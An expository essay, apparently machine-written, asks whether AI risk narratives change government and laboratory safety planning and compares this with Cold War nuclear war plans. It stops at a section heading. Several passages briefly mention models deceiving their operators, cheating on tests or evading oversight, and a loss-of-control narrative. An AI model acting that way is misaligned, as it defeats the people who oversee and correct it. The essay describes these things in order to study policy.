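# Whether and how AI risk narratives change safety planning in governments and laboratories

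## What it means for a risk narrative to change a safety plan

AI risk narratives are broad accounts of what could go wrong with artificial intelligence, why, and what people should do about it. Some describe machines escaping human control. Others describe terrorists getting capable help from AI, great powers racing to build the strongest systems, or new products causing ordinary harm to the people who live with them. Over roughly the past decade, these narratives have spread alongside company rules for releasing models, government bodies that test models, and laws governing the largest ones. Both supporters and critics often credit the narratives with producing these arrangements. Checking that causal claim requires first defining what would count as a change.

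Safety planning means the procedures, budgets and institutions that an organisation sets up against a risk. Procedures are written rules and routines, such as a rule that no model goes on sale until testers have reported on it. Budgets cover money, staff hours and computing time. Institutions are bodies with a mandate and some power to use it, such as a government testing institute or a company committee that can block a release. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a company can adopt a testing rule but hire nobody to run the tests, and a ministry can found an institute that has no right to see any models. A speech or a strategy paper is not by itself a change in safety planning, although it may announce one.

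Most of the arrangements concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Planners learn about the risks of these models mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask a model to find a security hole in a program, which measures ability, or give it a chance to cheat on an assignment, which measures tendency. The results carry over imperfectly to real use, as the digital-policy project CADE notes in *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The report itself, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave society exposed. Planners facing this dilemma have to rely on something besides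 evidence, which probably gives broad narratives more influence than they would have in, say, road safety.

Planners cannot test a model before it exists, so they have sometimes used the size of its training run instead. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until its output fits a vast body of examples. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) as a trigger for regulation. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days of continuous work to reach that total. The largest training runs probably passed it in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI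 Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a lawyers' summary of the report. Although the threshold is technical, it rests on a view of the danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, object that it equates more computing with more capability and more capability with more harm, and leaves out what happens once people use the model.

### Three meanings of grand strategy

Students of foreign policy have long faced a similar question about grand strategy, a state's overall account of its aims, its threats and the means it will use. The political scientist Rebecca Friedman Lissner found in *What Is Grand Strategy?* (2018) that scholars largely agree on a definition but use the term to study three different things. Some treat grand strategy as a variable, the broad pattern of a state's behaviour, and try to explain it, for example by asking why Japan turned towards autarky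 in the late 1930s. Others study a planning process, such as the work behind the national security strategy that Congress requires of every American administration. Still others write blueprints for what a state ought to do, such as proposals for the United States to pull back from its forward positions abroad.

A risk narrative is closest to grand strategy in the sense of a blueprint, which is the sense that matters here as a possible cause. If it has any effects, they must appear in the planning process and then in behaviour. Blueprint and behaviour need to be distinguished because behaviour can fit a blueprint that nobody followed. Lissner cites Nina Silove, whose term "grand behavior" covers any pattern in how a state allocates its means, whatever the cause. Structural realists in international relations hold that the balance of power produces this pattern, and that strategy documents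 merely accompany a course the state would have taken anyway.

Lissner also notes that the evidence is thin. Scholars have mostly studied where grand strategies come from and know remarkably little about what they accomplish, even though strategies tend to fail during implementation, when they meet limited resources and bureaucratic resistance. Planning can also produce the narrative. David Edelstein and Ronald Krebs, whom Lissner discusses among the sceptics, argue that the ritual of writing a strategy encourages officials to tell a story that exaggerates threats.

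### Four accounts of AI risk and what a planner would do with each

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, holds the strongest version of this narrative. It argues that a machine more intelligent than humans would pursue its own goals and destroy humanity in the process, so governments must jointly build an "off switch" for its development. A planner who accepts a milder version would fund tests of whether models deceive their operators or evade oversight, restrict how developers use models internally, and want a body that can halt a training run. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate research priority alongside system evaluations.

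If the danger is misuse by hostile actors, planners shift their attention from the AI system to the people who might obtain it. They naturally try to restrict access by licensing developers, limiting what developers may release, and controlling exports of the chips that training requires. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, describe the drawbacks of this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Controls on nuclear weapons could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. They think AI has no equivalent and that models anyone can download trail the best ones by only months, so a government determined to deny access would have to keep tightening restrictions, first on open models and perhaps eventually on research.

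In the narrative of a race between states, the danger is a rival's lead. A planner who accepts this narrative would fund computing centres, protect trade secrets, deny chips to the rival and treat safety rules as a source of delay. President Trump's order of January 2025, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", uses this language, and Oldenburg and Papyshev read it as casting regulation as a potential hindrance to American supremacy. The same fear could also give a planner a reason to seek an agreement with the rival, if the planner expects both sides to cut corners.

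In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as an ordinary technology, comparable to electricity and the internet. They expect it to be transformative, but over decades, because firms and public bodies adopt new tools slowly. On this view, the harms to plan for come from how AI is used. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The safety plan that follows from this view is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. It would fund software patching, rewards for people who report security flaws, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and help for schools and hospitals that cannot defend themselves. Other scholars of present harms are less hopeful. They stress surveillance, the exploitation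 of workers and racial bias, and one of their organisations, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), wants affected communities to have the right to refuse a system entirely.

These programmes overlap, so a policy alone is not enough to identify which narrative, if any, led people to adopt it. A planner who fears terrorists and one who fears a rival state could both support export controls on chips. Testing before release is a response to both loss of control and misuse.

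### What manifestos can show

Oldenburg and Papyshev tried to sort the narratives by reading people who hold them. They chose one manifesto-style text for each of three groups: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) for existential risk, the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) for the accelerationists, who want faster development and few rules, and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) for critical scholarship. They compared the future each text describes, the social order and values it favours, the role it gives to science and technology, and the room it leaves for human choice. The groups disagree about nearly everything, but on their reading all three treat the future as settled unless the world adopts their own remedy. No text in the comparison represents the narratives about misuse or the race between states, although in their account of MIRI's argument an arms race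 drives development towards the point of no return.

Oldenburg and Papyshev then briefly review government policy in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China, and find policies that fit a deterministic view of AI. That fit cannot show that the view influenced the policies. *The Problem* dates from 2025, so it cannot have shaped Biden's 2023 order. Its ideas are far older, since the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about self-improving machines in 1966, but this only makes the text one example of an older narrative. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear whether such ideas reach officials through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and they leave the question to future interviews.

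Their main concept, the "sociotechnical imaginary", raises a further difficulty. They take it from Sheila Jasanoff, whose definition covers visions of desirable futures that are already "institutionally stabilized". If a vision must already be established in institutions to qualify, then every imaginary has influenced institutions by definition, and there are none without influence to compare it with. Reading more texts would not solve this. Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act, and such a collection can show what each group wanted lawmakers to believe, but not what the lawmakers acted on.

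### Four tests for a claimed effect

Political scientists study such claims through process tracing, which means examining the records of a decision for evidence of which possible causes influenced it. Alan Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, asks for evidence that decision makers held an idea, that it shaped their choice, and that it was more than a reflection of their material circumstances. His argument can be adapted into four tests for AI risk narratives.

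The narrative must have come before the decision it is said to have influenced. Jacobs looks for a source of the idea that is earlier than the decision and outside it, as when Judith Goldstein traced America's postwar free-trade policy to work in university economics departments decades before. Without such a source, the claim of influence usually fails, but finding one proves little because officials can make a choice first and then pick an existing idea that suits it.

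Documents or participants must also show that people used the narrative while deciding. Speeches are weak evidence, since politicians have a strong incentive to give public-spirited reasons for what they do. Private records are better. Yuen Foong Khong used minutes and letters to show that American officials weighing war in Vietnam repeatedly reasoned by analogy with Munich and Korea. What officials did not discuss can also be evidence. When German officials designed the first public pension scheme in 1889, they thought of it as insurance, and Jacobs found no sign that they discussed whether later governments might raid the fund, which was gone within thirty years. But an argument from silence needs fairly complete records, and few are open for decisions as recent as those on AI. Interviews fill some of the gap, but Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, warns that people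 who back a policy for other reasons often come to believe the arguments for it, and so sincerely misremember why they backed it.

A narrative can be credited with changing a plan only if rival explanations are weaker. For AI these include incidents, money, competition and changes of government. They often arrive together with the narrative, as when an accident opens a policy window, a short period in which proposals already prepared can pass. Researchers can address this by looking for cases where belief and interest would lead to different choices. In 1925 Britain chose to pay pensions out of current taxes, which was also the option likelier to please voters. But ministers had first proposed a scheme with a reserve fund, and a committee of civil servants, who did not face election, rejected the fund, arguing that politicians would spend it. That order of events favours belief over vote-seeking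 as the explanation, unless the civil servants were guessing what ministers wanted.

Finally, the change must have required some sacrifice and lasted. Jacobs looks for choices that hold steady while incentives shift. In Goldstein's case, Congress and successive presidents went on cutting tariffs as the country's trade position worsened and organised industries lobbied for protection. The sacrifice requirement is added to Jacobs's list here because people who do not believe in a danger can still make a gesture against it if they give up nothing by doing so. An office may survive out of habit, and sensible people may drop a policy because it failed, so persistence counts for most when someone had both a motive and the power to end the arrangement. No single strategy supplies what Jacobs calls a "smoking gun", so a claim needs support from several.

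### An invented case

Suppose a government runs an Institute for AI Safety with 120 staff and a budget of 40 million a year. After an election, a new minister renames it the Institute for AI Security, much as Britain and the United States renamed theirs in 2025, and gives a speech about hostile states. A year later, the institute runs the same tests with the same staff and budget.

The misuse narrative had circulated for years before the institute was renamed, so the timing is consistent with the claim that the narrative changed the institute. A memo in which advisers cited hostile actors would show that they used the narrative, though only to choose a name. A strong rival explanation is that the new government wanted to mark a break with the last one and would have renamed the institute anyway. The ministry paid only for a website and some stationery, and the next minister can easily reverse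 the decision. On this record, the narrative changed the institute's name but not its safety planning. Organisational researchers call this gap between formal policy and working practice decoupling.

Whether the narrative changed the safety plan depends partly on how the institute used its budget. If thirty of the staff moved from testing whether models deceive their operators to testing whether models help with cyberattacks, the institute's procedures changed even though its budget stayed the same. The answer also depends on what would have happened without the narrative. If the new government meant to close the institute and the director saved it by offering a security mission, the narrative kept the budget from being cut. It would still be unclear whether the minister believed the narrative or merely needed a reason to leave the institute open, though private papers might settle this if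 any survive.

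## Nuclear strategy and nuclear war plans, 1950 to 1980

Nuclear strategy is an older and better documented case in which broad ideas about danger supposedly changed what governments do. Between 1950 and 1980, American presidents and their advisers announced several doctrines for deterring or defeating the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. These announcements were declaratory policy, which is what a government says it would do, as opposed to what its operational plans provide for. Historians can now compare some of these doctrines with budgets, minutes and target figures that were secret at the time.

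The comparison is limited because the US government has never declassified a complete nuclear war plan from these years. Much of what historians know about the first plan comes from the papers of Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) recounts how the Navy opened these files in the summer of 1981, two graduate students copied figures from them by hand, and the Navy then reclassified them.

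### NSC-68 and the Korean War

In January 1950, President Truman authorised tests of whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, and asked the State and Defense departments to re-examine the country's objectives in peace and war. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb the previous August, and the Communists had won control of mainland China. Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the work on their reply, NSC-68.

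The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (7 April 1950) compared four courses: continuing current policies, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and building up the strength of the non-communist world much faster. It recommended the build-up. It argued that Soviet ideology ruled out any lasting compromise, and that by about 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough atomic bombs and aircraft to deter the United States from using its own bombs first. Because the American nuclear threat would then protect Western Europe less each year, the paper argued, the United States and its allies needed larger conventional forces. Containment was already official policy, which Truman had approved in a 1948 paper, NSC-20/4, but *NSC 68* differed in the scale of the effort it proposed and in its military emphasis.

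Nitze recalled in a 1993 lecture, reprinted in *NSC-68* (Drew, 1994), that the Soviet specialists George Kennan and Charles Bohlen thought the draft of NSC-68 exaggerated Moscow's desire to expand. Bohlen believed that Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home. The CIA's estimate of Soviet army strength was also inflated. It had counted 175 combat-capable divisions, but analysts later found that only a third were at full strength and another third were skeleton units.

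The paper contained no cost figures. Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted the government to settle its policy before its means. Nitze privately estimated that the programme would need about $40 billion a year for four or five years, roughly three times the existing military budget. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson had promised Truman to hold that budget to about $13 billion, and he suspected the State Department and the armed services of conspiring against his ceiling. Truman did not endorse the paper. On 12 April he sent it back to the National Security Council and asked for specific programmes and their costs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* judges that the paper seemed headed for obscurity.

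North Korea invaded the South on 24 June, Washington time. Truman approved the paper's conclusions on 30 September, while officials were still working out the costs. Chinese troops drove back the American and UN forces in November, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, decided to complete the build-up two years earlier than planned. Truman approved a four-year programme on 14 December and declared a national emergency two days later. The defence budget for fiscal 1951 reached $48.2 billion, more than three and a half times Johnson's ceiling.

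Truman's review of NSC-68 had barely begun when the Korean War broke out, so it is uncertain what would have happened without the war. In December 1948, Defense Secretary James Forrestal had cited an earlier containment strategy, NSC-20/4, when he asked Truman to raise the military budget from $15 billion to $16.9 billion. The Soviet blockade of Berlin was then in its sixth month. Truman, who had called for cuts during his election campaign, was unconvinced. Because a containment strategy and a serious crisis had together failed to bring even a modest increase, it is hard to credit NSC-68 alone with tripling the budget.

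NSC-68 probably had more influence on how the government used the money. Nitze recalled that most of the increase went to improving conventional forces generally. Washington also sent troops to Europe, armed its allies and turned the North Atlantic Treaty into a military organisation with its own command. The fighting in Korea did not require any of this, and NSC-68 had called for stronger defences in Europe before the war began. Nitze was not a neutral witness to his own influence, and officials may have concluded that Europe needed stronger defences from watching a Soviet-backed army cross a border. Still, the records fit a policy window in which the war made large spending acceptable and NSC-68 offered a programme ready to adopt. Military spending fell after the Korean armistice of 1953 but stayed far above $13 billion.

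### Massive retaliation and the first single war plan

President Eisenhower took office in 1953 determined to reduce that spending. In January 1954 his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, said the United States would no longer try to match every communist army on the ground. It would rely instead on its capacity to retaliate at once, "by means and at places of our own choosing". Listeners understood this to mean nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union or China, even in response to a local attack, and the press called it massive retaliation. Nitze's group had concluded from the growth of the Soviet arsenal that the West needed more conventional forces, but Eisenhower thought the country could not afford them indefinitely. His administration shrank the Army and gave the Air Force the largest share of the defense budget.

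The reliance on nuclear bombing predated the speech. Holloway writes that in the late 1940s American planners already expected to lose most of Western Europe to a Soviet offensive and to respond with strategic bombing from Britain and elsewhere. In a talk included in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *More Bang for the Buck*, the historian David Rosenberg dates the growth of Western dependence on nuclear weapons to the whole period from 1945 to 1960. The doctrine may have strengthened this trend and given it a public rationale.

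Even under massive retaliation, the United States at first had no single plan for nuclear war. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, and the American commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific each had their own targets. Several commanders might plan to bomb the same airfield, or one might send aircraft past it just as another's bomb exploded. In 1960 Eisenhower approved combining the plans and put SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, in charge of a joint staff to do it. The staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal 1962, or SIOP-62, which took effect in April 1961.

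In September 1961, President Kennedy received a briefing on how planners had chosen the targets, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961). Most of the text is public because Sagan pressed for its release and published it in *SIOP-62* (1987). The planners began with the Bombing Encyclopedia, a catalogue of more than 80,000 potential targets, and cut it to 3,729 installations that they considered essential to attack. Many were close enough together for one explosion to destroy several, so the planners grouped them into 1,060 aiming points, called desired ground zeros.

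The number of weapons then depended on how sure planners wanted to be. Their guidance required at least a 75 percent chance that the weapons needed for each target would arrive. It also set levels of damage. From a partly censored draft, Burr infers that planners sought a 90 percent probability of severely damaging nuclear forces and of destroying half the industrial floor space in cities.

A hypothetical example shows how such requirements increase the number of weapons needed. Suppose each weapon has a 60 percent chance of reaching the target, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n weapons arrives is 1 − (1 − 0.6)^n, or 84 percent for two weapons, about 94 percent for three and 97 percent for four. Raising the requirement from 75 to 97 percent therefore doubles the number of weapons needed from two to four, and on average more than two of those four will explode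 on the target. Admiral Burke complained that planners had set the requirement at 97 percent for 202 of the aiming points.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, heard a similar calculation when he visited SAC headquarters in February 1961. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told him that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force, while raising it to 99 percent would double it. These figures almost exactly match the formula, in which the number of weapons is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted chance of failure. Lowering the requirement to 70 percent multiplies the force by log 0.3 / log 0.1, or about 0.52, and raising it to 99 percent multiplies the force by log 0.01 / log 0.1, or exactly 2. A technical choice about confidence could therefore affect the size of the arsenal as much as a choice between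 doctrines.

With enough warning, the United States would have launched 2,244 aircraft and missiles carrying 3,267 nuclear weapons, about three for every aiming point. The portion kept on alert carried 1,685. Rosenberg (1983), in *The Origins of Overkill*, and the journalist Fred Kaplan both took figures from Burke's files. Kaplan gives 7,847 megatons and 285 million dead for the whole force. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives another estimate, which also includes 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths. The planning staff probably underestimated casualties, because they counted blast damage but ignored the fires that nuclear explosions would start.

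The minutes and letters suggest that massive retaliation led less directly to SIOP-62 than it first appears. In November 1958, Eisenhower recoiled from a study in which the United States dropped a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, and asked for a smaller set of targets. He ordered a further study of whether to aim at military forces, cities or a mixture. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*, this study led to the SIOP. The study recommended the mixture, the option with the widest range of targets, and Eisenhower accepted it in February 1960 despite his worries about excessive destruction. Late that year his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, inspected the finished plan and reported that its damage requirements might produce overkill, destruction beyond any military need. Eisenhower told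 an aide that the numbers frightened him. He wanted a force sized for deterrence, but had only weeks left in office.

Rosenberg traces the outcome largely to SAC's growing power over the other services. Each improvement in intelligence added targets, and each target gave the Air Force a reason to ask for more weapons. The Army and Navy objected to the fallout and the waste, but they also had interests of their own. The Navy, for example, wanted a larger role for its Polaris submarines. SAC argued that only its headquarters had the computers to plan such an attack, but a Navy inquiry found that computers did less than 5 percent of the targeting work. General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, considered SIOP-62 a plan to use whatever weapons were available, with no precise objective to limit their number.

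SIOP-62 also departed from NSC 5904/1, a 1959 policy paper that Eisenhower had approved. The paper provided for strikes on selected targets in the Soviet Union, and on China and other communist countries "as necessary". The planners put all these targets on a single list. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked what would happen if China was not fighting. Power reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of leaving China out, because that would ruin the plan. The official briefing allowed for withholding some strikes, including those on most targets in Eastern Europe, but warned Kennedy that carrying out only part of the plan involved "grave risks".

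### Flexible response after 1961

Kennedy's advisers wanted a president to have choices between surrender and an all-out nuclear attack. Under the strategy they promoted, flexible response, stronger conventional forces in Europe would let the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) resist a limited Soviet attack without nuclear weapons. If nuclear war came anyway, the United States would first strike the Soviet Union's nuclear forces and spare its cities, holding back enough weapons to threaten those cities later. Attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces are called counterforce.

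The revised plan, SIOP-63, took effect on 1 August 1962, about fifteen months after the Pentagon's civilian leaders sent the commands their first proposals for new guidance. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) describes the changes using the planning staff's history. Planners divided the targets into nuclear forces, other military forces, and cities with the forces near them. They built five main options from these groups, two for striking first after warning of an imminent Soviet attack and three for responding to an attack already detected. Presidents could also exempt particular countries. The staff counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action, compared with fourteen launch options in SIOP-62. Those earlier options had depended mainly on how much time the forces had to prepare.

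These changes in procedure were real, but they did little to reduce the expected destruction. The guidance still required a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to nuclear sites, and significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the hundred largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. One insider described SIOP-63 as "five choices for massive retaliation". The planning staff doubted that a president could choose among the options once a war had begun, because the first explosions would probably destroy the communications needed to give selective orders.

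Sparing cities even gave the military a new reason to ask for weapons. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes how analysts kept finding more Soviet nuclear installations, which raised the number of warheads a counterforce attack required. McNamara did not press for a deeper revision of the plan. He was confident that he and the president could improvise a smaller attack in a real crisis. Perhaps they could have, but the flexibility would then have come from their judgement at the time, with little help from the written plan.

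Gavin (2001), in *The Myth of Flexible Response*, argues that the change in strategy was mostly talk. His later book includes a chapter of the same name, which historians and political scientists debated in Hymans, Long and colleagues (2013), in *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*. By Austin Long's account of the chapter, Kennedy never committed himself to a serious conventional defence of NATO because he worried about how many dollars went abroad to keep American troops in Europe. Like Eisenhower, he relied on being willing to use nuclear weapons first. Gavin also treats nuclear policy as part of a wider bargain over Germany, in which Washington wanted to reassure West Germany while keeping it from acquiring its own bomb. Another reviewer, Leopoldo Nuti, notes that NATO plans kept relying on massive nuclear use even after the alliance formally adopted flexible response in 1967.

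Hymans summarises Gavin as finding that the shift was "almost entirely rhetorical". That seems too strong for the American war plan, whose categories and options changed within two years of Kennedy's inauguration. In July 1961, Kennedy also asked Congress for more than $3 billion in additional defence spending, much of it for conventional forces. But he did so during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over West Berlin, and the outflow of dollars later pushed the United States towards reducing its troops in Europe. Gavin's argument is most persuasive on whether the United States meant to fight a long conventional war there.

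The Berlin crisis is also a rival explanation for the changes in the nuclear plan. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum to Kennedy's military adviser General Maxwell Taylor, warned that SIOP-62 might be the wrong plan for a war that began there. Planners had designed SIOP-62 to respond to a Soviet attack on the United States, but in a fight over Berlin Kennedy might have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. Maloney, in *Berlin*, also regards the allies' secret contingency plans for the city as a forerunner of flexible response, and credits Canada with some influence on them. Kugler (1991), in *The Great Strategy Debate*, gives more weight to the fact that the Soviet Union was acquiring nuclear forces that could survive an American attack. On that account, massive retaliation was losing credibility anyway, and the strategists contributed by proposing a replacement.

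### Limited nuclear options, 1969 to 1983

President Nixon saw the options in the war plan on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later called the plan a "horror strategy". *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) cites a 1971 study in which the smallest option would have used about 3,200 bombs and warheads, and the largest about 4,200. Kissinger thought no enemy would believe a threat to use thousands of weapons over a regional crisis. He wanted plans for much smaller strikes that would show American resolve and might end a war before it reached the cities.

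The White House took years to get limited nuclear options. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs reported that the existing plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. When Kissinger flew to SAC headquarters in 1970 to learn more, his hosts deliberately withheld parts of the plan. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, appointed a panel under the Pentagon's research chief, John Foster, in early 1972, and an interagency group developed its proposals the following year. Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) on 17 January 1974. It ordered a wide range of limited options, including regional ones, aimed at ending a nuclear war at the lowest feasible level of conflict.

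Detailed Pentagon guidance followed in April, and a new war plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976, two years after the directive and seven after Nixon's first briefing. Part of the delay was technical. General Weinel, who directed the Joint Staff, had warned that expanding the options would take up to two years because planners did not know which targets mattered most. Government researchers had also found that the government's main command centres were unlikely to survive long enough to direct a limited nuclear war.

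The new plan again changed the options more than the destructiveness. Kissinger told Nixon that the aim was now to prevent the Soviet Union's early recovery as a great power, rather than the wholesale destruction of its forces, people and industry. The April guidance nonetheless called for moderate damage to about 70 percent of the factories and other facilities supporting the Soviet war economy, and allowed damage expectations of 90 percent or higher for some targets. The passages on limited options remained general. The environmental group NRDC's *US Nuclear War Plan* later found that even a precise attack on Russian nuclear forces would cause widespread civilian deaths from fallout.

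Officials disagreed about whether a nuclear war could stay limited. Kissinger believed that Soviet leaders would look for reasons not to escalate. William Colby, the director of the CIA, replied that they might escalate through misunderstanding. State Department planners feared that the idea of limited nuclear war would make American leaders overconfident. Kissinger wrote on their paper that it was good but that he disagreed with much of it. In August 1974 the CIA judged the Soviet Union unlikely to adopt limited strikes for a war between the two homelands. No war tested these predictions, but the directive clearly affected planning, since officials wrote new guidance and a new plan in response to it.

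The theory of limited war is only part of the explanation. By the early 1970s, the Soviet nuclear arsenal roughly matched the American one, and Washington needed a way to make its promise to defend Europe believable. Researchers at the Air Force and at RAND, a research corporation that worked largely for the Air Force, had studied selective strikes in the late 1960s. Their work may have influenced the Foster panel, although Burr considers the link unproven. In the 2013 roundtable, Long also points to a change in procurement. James Schlesinger, Defense Secretary from 1973, began a programme to make the Navy's Trident missiles accurate enough to hit hardened missile silos. This suited both the new doctrine and Schlesinger's older aim of regaining an advantage over the Soviet Union.

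President Carter went further in Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), signed on 25 July 1980. He asked for plans that could keep working through a long nuclear war, with more emphasis on targeting Soviet military forces and political leaders, and for communications that could survive the first attacks. The directive drew on several years of reviews, during which his administration had already given lower priority to destroying economic recovery targets. Reagan replaced it with National Security Decision Directive 13 in October 1981. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) includes both directives among the core presidential documents. A substantially revised plan, SIOP-6, did not take effect until October 1983. The administration had changed and military spending had risen sharply by then, so it is difficult to say how much of the plan came from Carter.

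### Bomber bases and electronic locks

Two other pieces of analysis changed practice more directly, though neither was a grand theory of deterrence. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to choose sites for bomber bases overseas. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician, and several colleagues examined how far each possible base was from its targets, from good entry points through Soviet defences and from its own supplies, and how easily Soviet aircraft could reach it. Including this last factor shifted the study's focus from construction costs to whether the bombers would survive. A surprise atomic attack could destroy them at the bases near the Soviet Union from which they were due to fly.

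Wohlstetter's team compared four ways to operate bombers: from advanced bases close to the Soviet Union, from intermediate bases further back, from the United States with refueling in the air, and from the United States with brief landings overseas to refuel. The team judged the last best because it reduced the time that bombers spent within easy reach of an attack and cost less than relying entirely on tanker aircraft. The team gave some ninety briefings to Air Force officers, who accepted the central recommendation in late 1953. RAND published the full study, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, the next year.

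This is better evidence of influence than a doctrine that happens to resemble a plan, because the analysts proposed a specific arrangement and the Air Force examined it and changed how it meant to use its bases. But there are other possible explanations for the change. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, while the proposal was still under discussion. SAC's commander, Curtis LeMay, already disliked depending on foreign bases and was acquiring tankers and longer-range bombers. The Air Force might have made similar changes without Wohlstetter, perhaps later and at greater expense. The recommendation also protected SAC's bombers without requiring the command to give up targets or weapons, so generals had less reason to resist it than a smaller SIOP.

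The second case is about permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND studied the risk that a weapon might explode by accident or be detonated without authorization. No accidental nuclear explosion had happened, but they argued that this could not prove the risk negligible, particularly as the armed forces built more weapons and handled them more often. They recommended stronger safeguards against mechanical failure and against disturbed or disobedient individuals.

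The problem became more urgent in late 1960, when members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft ready for take-off with American nuclear bombs attached. In some cases, a single American sentry was there to stop an unauthorised flight. American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons, and the committee doubted that a sentry with a rifle was enough to meet this requirement. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who travelled with the group, encouraged engineers at the Sandia laboratory to develop a lock. The committee sent its findings to Kennedy in February 1961. On 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, he ordered such locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces.

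In this case the changes were to hardware as well as instructions, because nuclear weapons were fitted with a lock. The general fear of accidental war was only one reason for the lock. The inspectors had found a legal and practical weakness, and in January 1961 a B-52 bomber had broken up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Kennedy also wanted tighter personal control during the Berlin crisis. The lock met these concerns without requiring the allies to give up the weapons or American commanders to rewrite their target lists.

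Adoption of the locks was uneven for weapons outside Europe. The Navy kept them off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, partly because it feared that a crew might never receive the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that SAC kept the separate launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros until the late 1970s. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, SAC installed the safeguard but cancelled its effect, which would be an extreme example of decoupling.

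The table compares the cases. Delays run from the announcement, directive or study to the first corresponding plan or decision, unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Doctrine or study | What people said | What changed in money or plans | Delay | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSC-68, 1950 | The West must build up its forces quickly | Budget rose from about $13 billion to $48.2 billion; more troops for Europe | Nearly six months to approval, eight to a costed programme | Korean War |
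| Massive retaliation, 1954 | Nuclear strikes could answer even a local attack | Smaller Army and larger Air Force share; SIOP-62 combined existing plans | Seven years to a single plan, although bombing plans came earlier | Budget limits and SAC's power |
| Flexible response, 1961 | A president needs choices short of all-out war | Five main options in SIOP-63; overkill remained | About fifteen months from first proposed guidance | Berlin crisis and Soviet forces able to survive attack |
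| NSDM-242, 1974 | Small strikes might end a war early | New categories of attack in SIOP-5; large options remained | Two years | Soviet nuclear parity |
| PD-59, 1980 | Plans must work through a long nuclear war | Further revision in SIOP-6 | Three years | Reagan's election and military build-up |
| Bomber-base study, 1951 to 1954 | Bombers must survive a surprise attack | Overseas bases became refuelling stops | About two years from the start of the study | SAC's own preferences and the Soviet thermonuclear test |
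| Permissive action links, 1958 to 1962 | Weapons need protection against accident and unauthorised use | Order for coded locks on NATO weapons | Under four years from the RAND study, about eighteen months from the inspection | Custody law, the 1961 bomber crash and Kennedy's wish for control |

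## How scholars explain the link between ideas and practice

In most of the nuclear cases, a new doctrine coincided with a war, a crisis, a budget dispute or a change of president. Scholars disagree about how much the doctrines contributed. Sceptics think officials mostly choose on other grounds and then find a theory to justify the choice. Their opponents think theories and stories determine which options officials consider.

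### The dispute over influence

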